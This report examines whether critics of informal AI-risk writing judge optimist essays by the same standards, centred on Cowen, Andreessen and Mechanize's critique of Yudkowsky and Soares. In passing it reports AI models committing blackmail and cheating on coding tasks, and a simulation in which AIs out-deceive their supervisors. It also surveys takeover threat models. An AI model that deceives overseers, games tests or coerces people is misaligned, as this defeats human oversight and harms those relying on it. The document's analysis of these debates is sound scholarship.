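# Whether Critics of Informal AI-Risk Writing Hold Optimist Essays to the Same Standard

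## What the charge says and how it can be tested

Much of the best-known writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence is informal. Blog posts, online essays, scenarios and popular books, published without review by a scholarly journal, argue that AI may cause a catastrophe. The risk of the worst catastrophes, human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, is called existential risk. Opposing informal writing, some of it by investors and heads of AI companies, argues that AI will bring great benefits, or that the danger is small or manageable. This report calls such texts "optimist essays."

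Critics of the risk literature often object to its method, citing missing peer review, untestable predictions, and probabilities with no data behind them. Defenders answer that optimist essays have the same faults and that the same critics don't object to them there. If the defenders are right, the critics practise asymmetric scrutiny, which means holding one side's texts to a standard they don't apply to the other side's texts with the same faults.

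The complaint appears in its plainest form in a January 2026 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence to direct money and careers to where they do most good. In *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, fergusq (2026) attacked recent arguments that human-level AI is near, chiefly for using stories as proof and relying on home-made predictive models. Another user replied that sceptics often mark such arguments down for skipping peer review, yet never give neutral criteria for what counts as evidence. This commenter added that peer review itself has little evidence behind it, since later teams have failed to reproduce many published findings. In reply, fergusq conceded that review only removes the most blatantly bad papers, and said the real test of a study is the criticism it receives after publication.

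The commenter compared AI-risk arguments with laboratory science, where animal models imperfectly stand in for patients, and did not mention optimist essays. Including those essays is a further step, but fergusq's reply shows why it matters. The reply replaces one standard (review beforehand) with another (scrutiny afterwards), and a critic who does that has to apply the new standard to both sides too.

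### Why the argument happens on blogs

Part of the explanation is that alignment research, the field behind the risk literature, grew up largely on websites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The field studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. *An Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026), which announced plans for a peer-reviewed journal, reported that some kinds of work have no pool of suitable reviewers, that careful conceptual papers stand a poor chance at machine-learning conferences if they do not raise a score on an accepted benchmark, and that every existing venue is slow. It added that forums avoid these problems, but generally without providing quality certification or institutional legitimacy, and that fashion can pull attention away from work that deserves it. An earlier call for such a journal, *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, mentions another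 drawback. Readers find new work by following particular researchers and the Alignment Forum, which does little for openness to new ideas.

Some researchers choose not to publish in journals. One of them, commenting on *Publish or perish*, a post about whether alignment researchers should write for academic audiences, reported two years of full-time alignment work without a single peer-reviewed paper about it and said the decision was not even close. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues for informality in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He says people get thoughtful criticism by posting a wrong answer at length on the internet and then using the feedback to make their model less wrong.

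These reasons apply better to technical research than to scenarios or trade books, which are written for the general public and are unlikely to be submitted to a journal anyway. Even the new journal would reject most of them. In *The Alignment Journal* (2026), the editors say they decline position essays without peer review if the essays lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and that for now they are unlikely to review work on governance or AI's effects on society.

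Optimist essays would meet the same refusal, because they are published in the same kinds of places as the AI-risk writing. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, publishes his forecasts on a personal blog. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses a personal website, and the investor Marc Andreessen uses his venture capital firm's website.

### What peer review can certify

In *Evidence on peer review*, Goldbeck-Wood (1999) defined peer review as the process by which experts advise editors on the value of manuscripts, and remarked on the "almost religious mystique" around it. An editor usually sends a paper to a few specialists, who report its faults and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor then decides. A published paper has therefore survived some expert reading, and its authors have often had to tone down claims that went beyond their data. A participant in the Effective Altruism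 Forum thread emphasized this last point, saying that journals referee the presentation of research as well as its substance.

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have tested how much a favourable decision means. In 2014 they had two separate committees judge the same 166 submissions. One committee accepted 43 and the other 44, with only 22 papers in common, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Two committees choosing that many papers at random would have shared about 11, so the decisions were not purely random. Still, about half of the papers each committee accepted were rejected by the other. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and agreement on the very top papers was even lower. If the conference had accepted only the papers that reviewers chose for special presentation, the committees would have accepted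 29 and 25, with 3 in common, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

Reviewers also miss errors. When editors at a medical journal planted major mistakes in manuscripts, most reviewers caught only about a quarter of them. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, argued that a short list of errors doesn't necessarily mean a failed review, because a reviewer who has seen enough to reject a paper may write one quick paragraph and go back to work. Another correspondent, responding to the suggestion that everything could go on the web for the world to judge, agreed that peer review is flawed but thought it naive to claim that the internet alone would bring scientists together.

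The best argument for peer review is that some people have to rely on work they cannot check themselves. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom* points out that decision-makers lack the time, and often the ability, to evaluate every technical field. Nearly every academic discipline has settled on peer review, and governments use it where they can. The post contrasts peer review with the forums' comment sections and upvote counts.

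Lay readers can reasonably have less confidence in an essay that hasn't been peer reviewed, but this gives them no reason to prefer one unreviewed essay to another. A critic who criticizes a risk scenario for lacking peer review and then recommends an investor's unreviewed manifesto needs another reason for treating them differently.

### Isolated demands for rigor

Defenders of risk writing think its critics are making "isolated demands for rigor." The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander coined the phrase in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) for a strict standard that someone invokes only against claims they dislike. In his example, some conservatives object to sex education in public schools because their taxes then support something they believe is wrong. As a general rule, that would also excuse liberals from paying for wars and libertarians from paying for nearly anything.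 Someone who would never accept the general rule, and brings it up only over sex education, is using it just to attack a policy they oppose.

A second case in the essay, closer to the dispute about AI, imagines an official who judges research on the minimum wage. When economists find that a minimum wage helps, the official asks for a stricter statistical threshold, then for a randomised trial, then for proof that unfavourable studies have not gone unpublished. When a survey of six restaurants in Ohio shows a faint, statistically insignificant trend the other way, the official declares the matter settled. Alexander sympathises with each demand on its own, and the unfairness appears only when someone compares the two verdicts.

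Alexander does not object to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's doubts about the mathematics behind IQ, because Shalizi criticizes everything for lacking statistical rigor. Harsh criticism alone therefore doesn't show that a critic is biased.

Showing that a critic is inconsistent does not make the criticised text more reliable. If a scenario's numbers are invented, that remains a flaw even if optimists invent theirs too. Alexander is also an interested party, since he later co-wrote *AI 2027*, among the most criticised risk scenarios. Readers can therefore ask whether he holds optimists to the same standard as risk writers.

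### Three claims in one

People who complain of a double standard can mean several things, and the evidence for one may be worthless for another.

They may mean that optimist essays get *less criticism*. To test this, one can count reviews and rebuttals and compare the number with each text's readership. A run of long, hostile newspaper reviews of an optimist essay would be evidence against the claim. Low counts are harder to interpret, because people leave an essay unanswered both when they agree with it and when they think it too silly to answer.

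Or they may mean that optimist essays get *a different kind of criticism*. Methodological criticism is about how an author reached a conclusion, including the evidence, the model, the sources and whether anyone could test it. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group concerned with the social effects of automated systems, is an example. It faults risk writers for treating the arrival of superintelligence as a given, and calls their borrowed mathematics "a mere pretense of theoretical rigor". Criticism of motive or values is about an author's interests, politics or morals, and leaves the reasoning unexamined. Risk writers get this kind too. One commenter in the forum thread wrote that effective altruism has an incentive to spread stories of doom because they recruit people to its cause. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the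 stories are true. The equivalent criticism of an optimist who is an investor is that he owns shares in what he praises.

One can test this claim by sorting the criticisms of each text by kind and comparing the proportions. These could easily suggest a different conclusion from the total number of criticisms. An optimist essay might draw more hostility than any risk essay and still escape methodological criticism, because nearly all the hostility is about the author's wealth and nobody asks for a formal model.

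The most serious accusation is that a critic holds optimist essays to a lower standard, accepting from an optimist what the same critic rejects from a pessimist. Establishing this requires an example of a critic who dismissed one text for a fault and then endorsed another with the same fault, which counting and sorting cannot provide. The accusation fails if the critic faulted both texts, or has a reason for the difference and would still apply it with the sides reversed. The most likely reason is the burden of proof, which requires people to support their claims with evidence or have them set aside. The post by fergusq makes this argument when it asks for more evidence from anyone who calls for drastic action on AI. The argument has merit, but it excuses optimists less than it may seem to, because a forecast that AI will cure most diseases is also a claim about the world, and people may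 act, or decline to act, because of it.

The opposite charge is that risk writing is treated more gently. A participant in the same thread, with experience of both academia and effective altruism, judged scholarly standards in effective altruism substantially worse than in academia and complained that people in the movement accept *AI 2027* at face value. All three claims can be reversed like this, and the same evidence bears on the reversed versions.

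### The matched comparison

The charge can be tested by comparing two texts that are alike in form and in kind of claim but opposite in outlook, and judging both by one stated standard. That standard has to name an exact fault, such as "gives a probability without saying how the author arrived at it", so that it can be applied to both texts. TFD (2026) explains in *Don't accuse your interlocutor of making arguments that aren’t rooted in evidence* that a vague accusation such as "no evidence" is useless because it may mean that the evidence does not support the conclusion, that a theoretical argument is wrong, or that the author gave no reasons at all, which rarely happens.

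Once the fault is named, the next step is to look for it in a risk essay and an optimist essay, and check whether the same critic raised it both times. Alexander recommends a similar test for a clever argument in favour of the Christian Gospels, which is to try it on Mormonism as a control group. A critic who objected in both cases is consistent. A critic who objected to the risk essay but praised the optimist essay despite the same fault has made an isolated demand, unless there is a good reason for the difference. Often the critic never wrote about the second text. Researchers can then look at comparable critics from the same publication or profession, but this gives evidence about the group's habits and little about any one person's fairness.

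A critic's silence about a work is generally weak evidence of a double standard, because nobody has time to review everything, and a scholar who criticizes one book in detail has no obligation to review one that argues the opposite.

The essays also differ in what they claim. A dated forecast is easier to check than a declaration of values. An essay that includes a model gives critics more to attack than one that does not, so a long list of errors may partly reflect its authors' openness. The famous cases are not a random sample, because essays become famous partly through the quarrels they start, and people who allege a double standard naturally cite the pairs that show one. A few matched pairs can prove that asymmetric scrutiny happens, or that a particular critic is innocent of it, but they cannot be used to estimate how common it is.

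The main texts for comparison are these:

- *Why AI Will Save the World*, by Marc Andreessen (June 2023): optimist, and dismissive of the fear that AI will kill people.
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, also by Andreessen (October 2023): optimist about technology in general, AI included.
- *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei (October 2024): optimist, on what powerful AI could do for health, wealth and peace if all goes well.
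- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors (April 2025): a risk scenario, told month by month, with forecasting models attached.
- *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (April 2025): optimist in the limited sense that it expects slow change and manageable danger.
- *The Gentle Singularity*, by Sam Altman (June 2025): optimist, a short forecast of rapid and mostly welcome progress.
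- *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (September 2025): a popular book arguing that superhuman AI built with present methods would cause human extinction.
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Amodei (January 2026): a risk essay by an author who had earlier written an optimist one.

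## Tyler Cowen's demand for a model and peer review

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University and co-founder of the blog Marginal Revolution, wants people who warn about AI to build formal models and put their work through peer review. His demand is more specific than those of most critics. He has also commented on an optimist essay and made AI forecasts of his own, so readers can check whether he holds those to the same standard.

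### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In March 2023 Cowen argued instead that nobody can know how AI will turn out. He wrote in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023) that people at the beginning of printing or of fossil fuels had little idea what would follow, and that people today are no better at predicting the medium-term results of a radical technology. He named both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Sam Altman among those who can't predict them. He responded to forecasts of extinction with "radical agnosticism," which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He also suspected that arguing at length makes people pessimistic by itself, since destruction is much easier to describe than the ways a society might hold together.

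Cowen was even-handed up to a point, since he dismissed nearly all the reactions he saw as "copes," including the optimists'. But in the same essay he predicted that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad, which no one can know if his argument about the printing press is right.

Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude from "the situation is completely uncertain" that "it will be fine." Alexander looked for a better argument behind Cowen's essay and considered three candidates.

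One argument is that the base rate for things that kill all of humanity is very low, so without strong evidence we should keep the estimate very low too. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. There is no base rate for that, but nobody would conclude that the ship is harmless. For AI, the base rate depends on which past events one counts. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's loose count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100 percent.

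Another candidate is that extinction is only one possibility among many, so if humanity dies in one of a hundred scenarios, the risk seems to be 1 percent. But that figure depends on how finely someone divides the list, and it can change without any new information. Suppose a person gives equal shares to three possibilities for the starship: friendly, indifferent and hostile. The chance of a hostile ship is one in three. Dividing "friendly" into traders, missionaries and scientists makes five entries and lowers the chance to 20 percent. Dividing "hostile" into three kinds as well raises it to three in seven, or 43 percent.

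The last candidate is a rule that the probability of anything unproven is zero. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when doctors found no studies on whether the new coronavirus could spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it could, though there was also no evidence that it couldn't. He thinks a person in that position has to make a best guess, and his own guess for human extinction from AI was 33 percent.

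Alexander is right that uncertainty doesn't make anything safe. His own rule for total ignorance, to say 50 percent, is shakier because it also depends on how the question is worded. "Will AI kill everyone or not?" gives a half, but adding a third possible outcome changes that to a third. He also didn't address the part of Cowen's essay that doesn't depend on probabilities. Cowen thought that America's long period of stability was ending whatever the country did about AI, that no international agreement was available, and that waiting might mean getting a Chinese version of the technology. Someone who thinks the danger is large could accept all three claims.

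Zvi Mowshowitz objected on different grounds. He would apply Cowen's agnosticism to nearly every technology, and to AI in the short run, but not to systems more intelligent than people. He argued that once humans no longer do the thinking that decides what happens, most outcomes are bad for them, and that this holds even if a reader rejects many of the detailed assumptions in doom stories. In effect, he denies that extinction is just one possibility among many. His argument depends heavily on the claim about "most outcomes," and a critic can fairly ask how he knows it is true.

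### The request for a model

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in a paper that natural selection would probably favour AIs over humans, and he put the probability of doom above 80 percent. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (April 2023), Cowen replied that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked why Hendrycks had not built one before reaching such an extreme conclusion.

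Cowen was specific about what the model should contain. People keep and recommend the AIs that please them, so selection should favour pleasing AIs, at least for a while. People can also use principal-agent contracts, which tie a worker's reward to results when no one can watch the worker's every move. In theory, such a contract can produce the best possible outcome if the worker doesn't mind risk, because the worker can bear the whole gain or loss. A worker who dislikes risk needs some protection from bad luck, and then has less reason to try hard. Cowen added that if AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, and selection would work against the shirkers.

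Cowen also asked how well tested a model should be before a prominent researcher publicly announces a figure like 80 percent. He conceded that many of his own papers consist of verbal arguments, but he wanted mathematics in this case because Hendrycks's conclusion was so extreme and the stakes were so high.

A month later he made the demand of the whole field. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, announced his appearance on the economics podcast EconTalk. According to the episode summary, he asked the "worriers" for a more convincing case and called them too willing to give up freedom. A forum post, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, quotes the central passage. Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end, and found that nobody had produced one in about twenty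 years of discussion. He said that Covid and climate change have models that people can inspect and dislike, and that researchers then test against data. He invited those worried about AI to join "the discourse of science" by presenting a model of their own.

Some forum users thought this was the wrong thing to ask for. One commenter on the challenge imagined going back ten million years and trying to model the threat the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate. Anyone who saw the danger would have had to tell a speculative story about apes inventing weapons. The example is a good argument against treating the absence of a model as evidence of safety. It is less useful for quantifying the danger, since a forecaster in that position could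 also have told a hundred stories that never came true.

Others pointed out that the fields Cowen admires are only partly mathematical. Equations can describe how an infection spreads, but forecasts of how the public would respond to Covid drew on behavioural science, much of which turned out to be wrong. Nobody has an equation that predicts whether China will go to war over Taiwan, and governments use war games and expert judgement instead. AI risk seems to be a similar mixture of technical and political questions.

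One participant offered the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI as an existing model, while doubting that Cowen would like it. Carlsmith breaks the route to catastrophe into steps, estimates how likely each one is if the earlier ones happen, and multiplies the probabilities. With six steps at 80 percent each, for example, the chance of the whole chain is about 26 percent. Readers can see where they disagree, but each probability is still somebody's judgement. Cowen's remarks to Hendrycks suggest he instead wanted a model that derives outcomes from the incentives of people and machines.

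### Two attempts to supply one

A commenter in the forum discussion built a small simulation and sent it to Cowen. In it, AI systems at first become better aligned with human wishes, but alignment collapses once they get better at deceiving humans than humans are at supervising them. The commenter considered the model too simple to be strong evidence and reported that Cowen agreed, finding it cool but "not actual evidence." That response is fair, because the model's result more or less restates its main assumption.

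*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes, came much closer to what Cowen had asked for. It models an economy in which profit-seeking firms use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI. Some machines steer production toward making more machines, at the expense of what people consume. Ely and Szentes find that competition between firms, which normally weeds out waste, weeds out these machines only if AI systems are perfectly transparent. Otherwise, the machines upset every efficient arrangement, and in the only stable outcome human consumption falls to catastrophic levels.

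Cowen welcomed an earlier draft of Ely and Szentes's paper in October 2023. Whether or not one agreed with it, he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), "we finally have a model of some of these claims." He also suggested changes to the model. Ely and Szentes had assumed that doubling all inputs doubles output, however large the economy gets, and Cowen thought rising costs might slow the machines' reproduction. Humans who caught a bad machine could only destroy it, and he wanted them to be able to write contracts too. He also proposed adding machines that prey on other machines instead of on people.

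So at least one model met Cowen's demand, in that he accepted it as a model and argued about its assumptions, as he had said on EconTalk that people should. He didn't say it had changed his mind about the danger. He also took the paper seriously as a draft, without waiting for a journal to accept it.

### Peer review and *AI 2027*

Peer review became prominent in Cowen's criticism in June 2025. The blogger titotal had published a long critique of the forecasting models behind *AI 2027*, finding serious faults in how the models were built and matched to past data. Cowen called the critique excellent in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025). He wrote that he had been saying for years that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling," and he saw the episode as vindication.

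It is odd support for the second half of that slogan, because *AI 2027* did include a published formal model, which Cowen had been asking risk writers for since 2023, and the model turned out to be the weak part. Publishing the model let titotal find its faults, which is a real argument for models, but equations can also make a guess look more solid than it is.

Mowshowitz replied incredulously to the first half, asking how the critique could possibly prove that *AI 2027* should have been submitted to a journal. Cowen had written only "traditional peer review," not "journal," although it is hard to see what else he could have meant. Mowshowitz's puzzlement is understandable, since the critique was an unreviewed blog post that had just provided, in public, the kind of scrutiny expected from a referee.

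A commenter on Mowshowitz's post gave probably the best defence of Cowen's position. The commenter argued that journal review would have brought criticism like titotal's before publication, and that an editor with no ties to the authors could have insisted on changes. As it was, fewer people would ever read titotal's critique than had read *AI 2027*. Most of the scenario's readers couldn't check its methods, and would see pages of supplementary analysis and assume that the authors knew what they were doing. The commenter also found the authors' replies to titotal unsatisfying, because they accepted some points and ignored others without saying why, which an editor would not have allowed. Review before publication doesn't rule out blog criticism afterwards. The commenter wanted peer review substantially reworked, but still thought its critics on the forums didn't understand its strengths.

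The point about timing is sound. It is less certain that referees would have found these errors, since the reviewers at a medical journal missed many planted mistakes, and titotal evidently spent far longer on *AI 2027* than referees usually spend on a manuscript.

Cowen himself engages with unreviewed work by people who fear AI. In Marginal Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz covers my podcast with Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), he recommended a very long blog post by Mowshowitz as "very good" and quoted a passage in which Mowshowitz accuses him of misinterpreting other people's statements in a way Cowen doesn't elsewhere. A critic who simply wanted to keep risk writers out of the conversation wouldn't have recommended the post or quoted that criticism.

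### Whether journals will take such papers

If journals won't consider work on extinction from AI, telling its authors to go through peer review amounts to telling them to stop. A professor of economics who specialises in growth theory wrote on LessWrong in 2025 that journal editors had seven times turned down a paper he wrote with a co-author, without sending it to reviewers. The paper was about human extinction and economic growth in an age of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. He said audiences at conferences and seminars had received it well. One of the journals specialises in the study of the future, and its editors said the topic was outside its scope.

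When an editor did send the paper out, the referees recommended rejection. One complained that the probabilities of doom were highly subjective and had no empirical support. The professor replied that they could hardly be otherwise, since measuring them would require a record of past civilisations destroyed by their machines. He added that the main argument doesn't depend on a particular probability, because even a very small chance of extinction is usually enough to justify spending more on prevention. A referee also found the definition of alignment too abstract and too far from practical implementation. The professor answered that nobody has yet solved the problem.

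This is one author's experience with one paper, and the author admits to being frustrated. The editors haven't given their side, and selective journals reject most submissions on any subject. Another researcher replied that, after many rejections, he had got about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review, and that papers on surviving a nuclear winter were even harder to publish. The professor himself mentioned that Chad Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, had published on AI extinction risk in a leading journal. So the demand can be met, though it apparently takes a lot of time, and Jones had a reputation that most authors lack.

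The referee in the account makes the same complaint about subjective probabilities that critics make about blog posts, so a risk writer who follows Cowen's advice may be rejected for the fault that peer review was supposed to fix. But the professor says that theoretical papers on the promises of advanced AI are also hard to publish, though less so than papers on its risks. If that is true, an optimist told to go to a journal would have some of the same trouble.

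### What Cowen asked of an optimist

In October 2024 Cowen linked to Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* in a Marginal Revolution post, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*. He quoted a passage in which Amodei suggests thinking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more gets done when intelligence increases but other things, such as time or raw materials, stay scarce. In his own two-sentence comment, Cowen did not ask for a model or peer review. He agreed with much of the essay but expected slower progress than Amodei did, because he thought human failings, institutions and laws were tighter limits.

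It would have been natural for Cowen to ask Amodei for a model here, since marginal returns are a core topic in economics and Amodei was making a verbal argument about them, much as Hendrycks had about evolution. Cowen listed the assumptions missing from Hendrycks's argument and asked how he had validated his figure, whereas he politely disagreed with Amodei about speed.

There are possible reasons for this other than favouritism. Hendrycks had put the probability of the end of the world above 80 percent, while Amodei was describing what could happen if things went well. Cowen also believes that the worriers want to restrict people's freedom, and he may think that anyone who asks for that should offer more proof. And he disagreed with Amodei on a point that matters a good deal to the essay's forecasts. Two sentences in a link post are too little evidence to show that he holds optimists to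 a lower standard, but they do show that he doesn't ask for a model every time someone makes a large claim about AI without one.

### Cowen's own forecasts

Far more evidence is available on how Cowen supports his own predictions. In an interview recorded at a 2024 conference, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. Cowen (2025) gave his reasons in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. Sectors that are slow to improve, such as government, take up a growing share of the economy. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, regulators will still approve drugs at the old pace. In some kinds of work the weakest contributor determines the result, and that contributor will soon be the human. New technologies usually spread more slowly than even sophisticated observers expect, and financial markets were not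 pricing in any rapid transformation.

These are serious arguments, and several come from established economic research. But Cowen calls the half point "very much a guess." He also writes that the standard growth models won't give reliable answers about AI, and that he can't satisfactorily model why growth has stayed so close to 2 percent for so long. He therefore announced his number without the kind of model he had wanted Hendrycks to build first. In his favour, he labelled it a guess, which Hendrycks does not seem to have done, and half a point is a far less startling claim than an 80 percent chance of doom.

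When Patel pointed out that Jones's growth model predicts explosive growth if AI in effect multiplies the population, Cowen rejected the model, saying that it relies too heavily on one factor and that the data don't support it. This is consistent with his call on EconTalk for models that people could examine and then accept or reject. He hasn't offered a model of his own for others to judge in the same way.

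A model might have been useful, because Cowen's growth estimate is hard to reconcile with his description of the future. An economy growing at 2.5 percent a year instead of 2 percent is about 16 percent larger after thirty years and 22 percent larger after forty. Cowen told Patel that this would "transform the entire world." In a later interview, Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he defended the half point by noting that information technology gave American productivity a boost of about that size between 1995 and 1998. He also predicted that within about forty years medicine will cure basically everything that kills people. He explained the gap by saying that growth statistics are bad at counting things that didn't exist before, such as a cure for pancreatic cancer. That is a reasonable point about statistics, but it means that modest growth figures can't count against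 the larger prediction. When the interviewer asked for a better measure, Cowen answered, "What life is like?"

The clearest inconsistency in Cowen's record is his prediction, made without a model or peer review, that most fatal disease will end within decades. In 2023 he had written that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term effects of a technology like AI. He made the prediction in conversation, where people speak loosely, and he would probably call it a guess. Still, a risk writer who made a similar prediction about extinction on a podcast could expect Cowen to ask for a model.

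Cowen's view of peer review has also changed since he urged it on people worried about AI. In *When will "the research paper" disappear in economics?*, Cowen (2026) asked whether the profession still needs the *American Economic Review*, one of its leading journals, to certify the best papers when AI can judge them. That same month he announced a monograph on economics and the AI revolution, which readers can download or explore through an AI version, according to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026). By then, academics were arguing about his career on social media. Past Speaks' *LLMs are Why Everyone Is Arguing About Tyler Cowen Right Now* (2026) reports that some admired him for swapping journals for a much larger audience, and others complained that his prestige let him shape public debate without peer review. Changing his mind about journals is not a double standard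 in itself. But if AI can now do a referee's work, the next *AI 2027* could have its model checked by an AI instead of a journal, and Cowen would have little reason to object.

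## Andreessen, Mechanize and a forum critic: demands for testable evidence

While Cowen asked people who fear AI for a model, other critics ask them for a falsifiable claim, meaning one that some possible observation would show to be false. These critics think the case for catastrophe is not falsifiable. The investor Marc Andreessen and the founders of the company Mechanize also write optimist essays, so readers can ask the same of their forecasts. The forum user fergusq objects more broadly to stories, home-made models and badly matched evidence.

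### Andreessen's questions

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on the website of his firm, a16z, Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argues that AI is math and code that people own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He calls the believers' position "non-scientific" and asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says the only answer he gets is that he can't prove the disaster won't happen.

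Those are fair questions, but Andreessen soon turns to the believers' motives. He had said earlier in the essay that impugning motives isn't enough, but he finds this position so extreme that he does it anyway. He suspects some AI builders of confessing guilt to inflate the importance of their work, says that professional risk researchers "are paid to be doomers," and compares the movement to an apocalyptic cult. The same reason for doubt would apply to Andreessen, who ends by promising his firm's backing to the engineers who build AI.

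His own forecasts are bold. Productivity growth "will accelerate dramatically," he wrote in a passage that Fortune (2023) quoted, and will bring new industries, jobs and higher wages. If output per hour kept growing at its old pace after most businesses had adopted AI, that would count against his forecast. But Andreessen doesn't say how much faster growth has to be, or by when. He also expects AI's gains to come quickly only "if we let it," so he could blame regulators for any disappointment. Three years later, in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he said that AI's largest economic effects were still ahead and that many of the biggest barriers were institutional. He may well be right, and Cowen also blames institutions for slow growth. But Andreessen's forecast is hard to refute because he gives no date and could attribute any shortfall to these barriers.

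Andreessen also predicts, in a list in his a16z essay, that AI advisers will help commanders make better decisions and so reduce wartime death rates "dramatically." To test that, someone would have to compare wars fought with and without such advisers, and no two wars are alike. Andreessen doesn't say whose deaths he means or what rate he is starting from. If a war with AI advisers had an unusually high death rate, he could reply that the commanders had ignored their advice.

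Andreessen's claim about jobs is easier to test. He writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will," and a single lasting episode of mass unemployment caused by AI would refute that. He argues that machines make goods cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates work. Anyone can check those steps against past inventions, although a critic may doubt that they hold for a machine that can do every job.

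Andreessen shares the burden of proof with people who want to restrict AI, because he also demands drastic action, and his demand rests on his forecasts. He calls developing AI a moral obligation and wants the United States to push it into the economy as fast and hard as possible.

### The Mechanize essay, premise by premise

Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI labs train their models on tasks such as debugging an application. Its long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy. In November 2025 its founders published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they treated as the nearest thing to a standard statement of the case for doom. They argue much more carefully than Andreessen did.

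They begin with a moderate standard. They want Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of doom to follow from a theory that is supported by evidence and predicts something about earlier, weaker systems. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence.

Their next premise is that the book doesn't meet this standard. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods give AIs preferences very unlike human ones, and that once such AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues counted about 800 words of fictional dialogue and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company in the chapter that makes this case, and found effectively no research. An online appendix to the book lists real incidents, such as one model committing blackmail, another regularly cheating on coding tasks, and the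 chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler." Barnett and colleagues reply that these incidents are rare, and that they show human vices and so aren't evidence of alien drives.

S.K., who answered the essay passage by passage on a forum, pointed to the fascination with spirals that GPT-4o developed, which some Claude models seem to share but few people do. S.K. added that xAI had only told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and that human drives in a machine would offer little reassurance, given what ordinary Germans did under the Nazis. But "alien" and "human" are both loose words. If any odd behaviour counts as alien, and anything a person has ever done counts as human, both sides can cite the same examples.

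Barnett and colleagues then make the charge in their title. They think the theory "would most naturally predict" that AI would plot murder, yet millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence of a system's real goals, because companies trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. S.K. replied that no existing model could take over or survive on its own, so a plot would gain it nothing.

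There is a tension here, because if no observation could count against the theory, friendly chatbots can't either. Barnett and colleagues resolve it by saying that Yudkowsky and Soares either reinterpret their old claims when new evidence arrives or made them too vague to be proved wrong. That may be true, but to prove it, they would need to quote the old claims beside the new ones, and they quote only the book and its appendix.

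They also think the theory is weak even setting aside the missing evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced a species that likes ice cream. Barnett and colleagues point out that natural selection works only through the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, instead adjusts all of a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. They think training is more like human learning, in which a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

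A commenter on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that being able to change every number in a network doesn't mean knowing what to change. In practice, developers choose a fairly simple measure of error and a standard rule for updating the network, and both would fit easily into DNA. This objection weakens the contrast with evolution, but it doesn't support the prediction that trained AIs will want something lethal.

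The last premise is about whether engineers will get second chances. Yudkowsky and Soares believe they must solve the problem while AI is still weak, because a superintelligence that tries to kill everyone will succeed the first time. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period, in which AIs are like Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't conquer the world. During that period, they say, people will see problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This is a testable prediction about weaker systems, the kind they asked Yudkowsky and Soares for. If AIs of middling power start to resist control and developers repeatedly fail to correct them, people will know that Barnett and colleagues were wrong before any AI is able to kill everyone.

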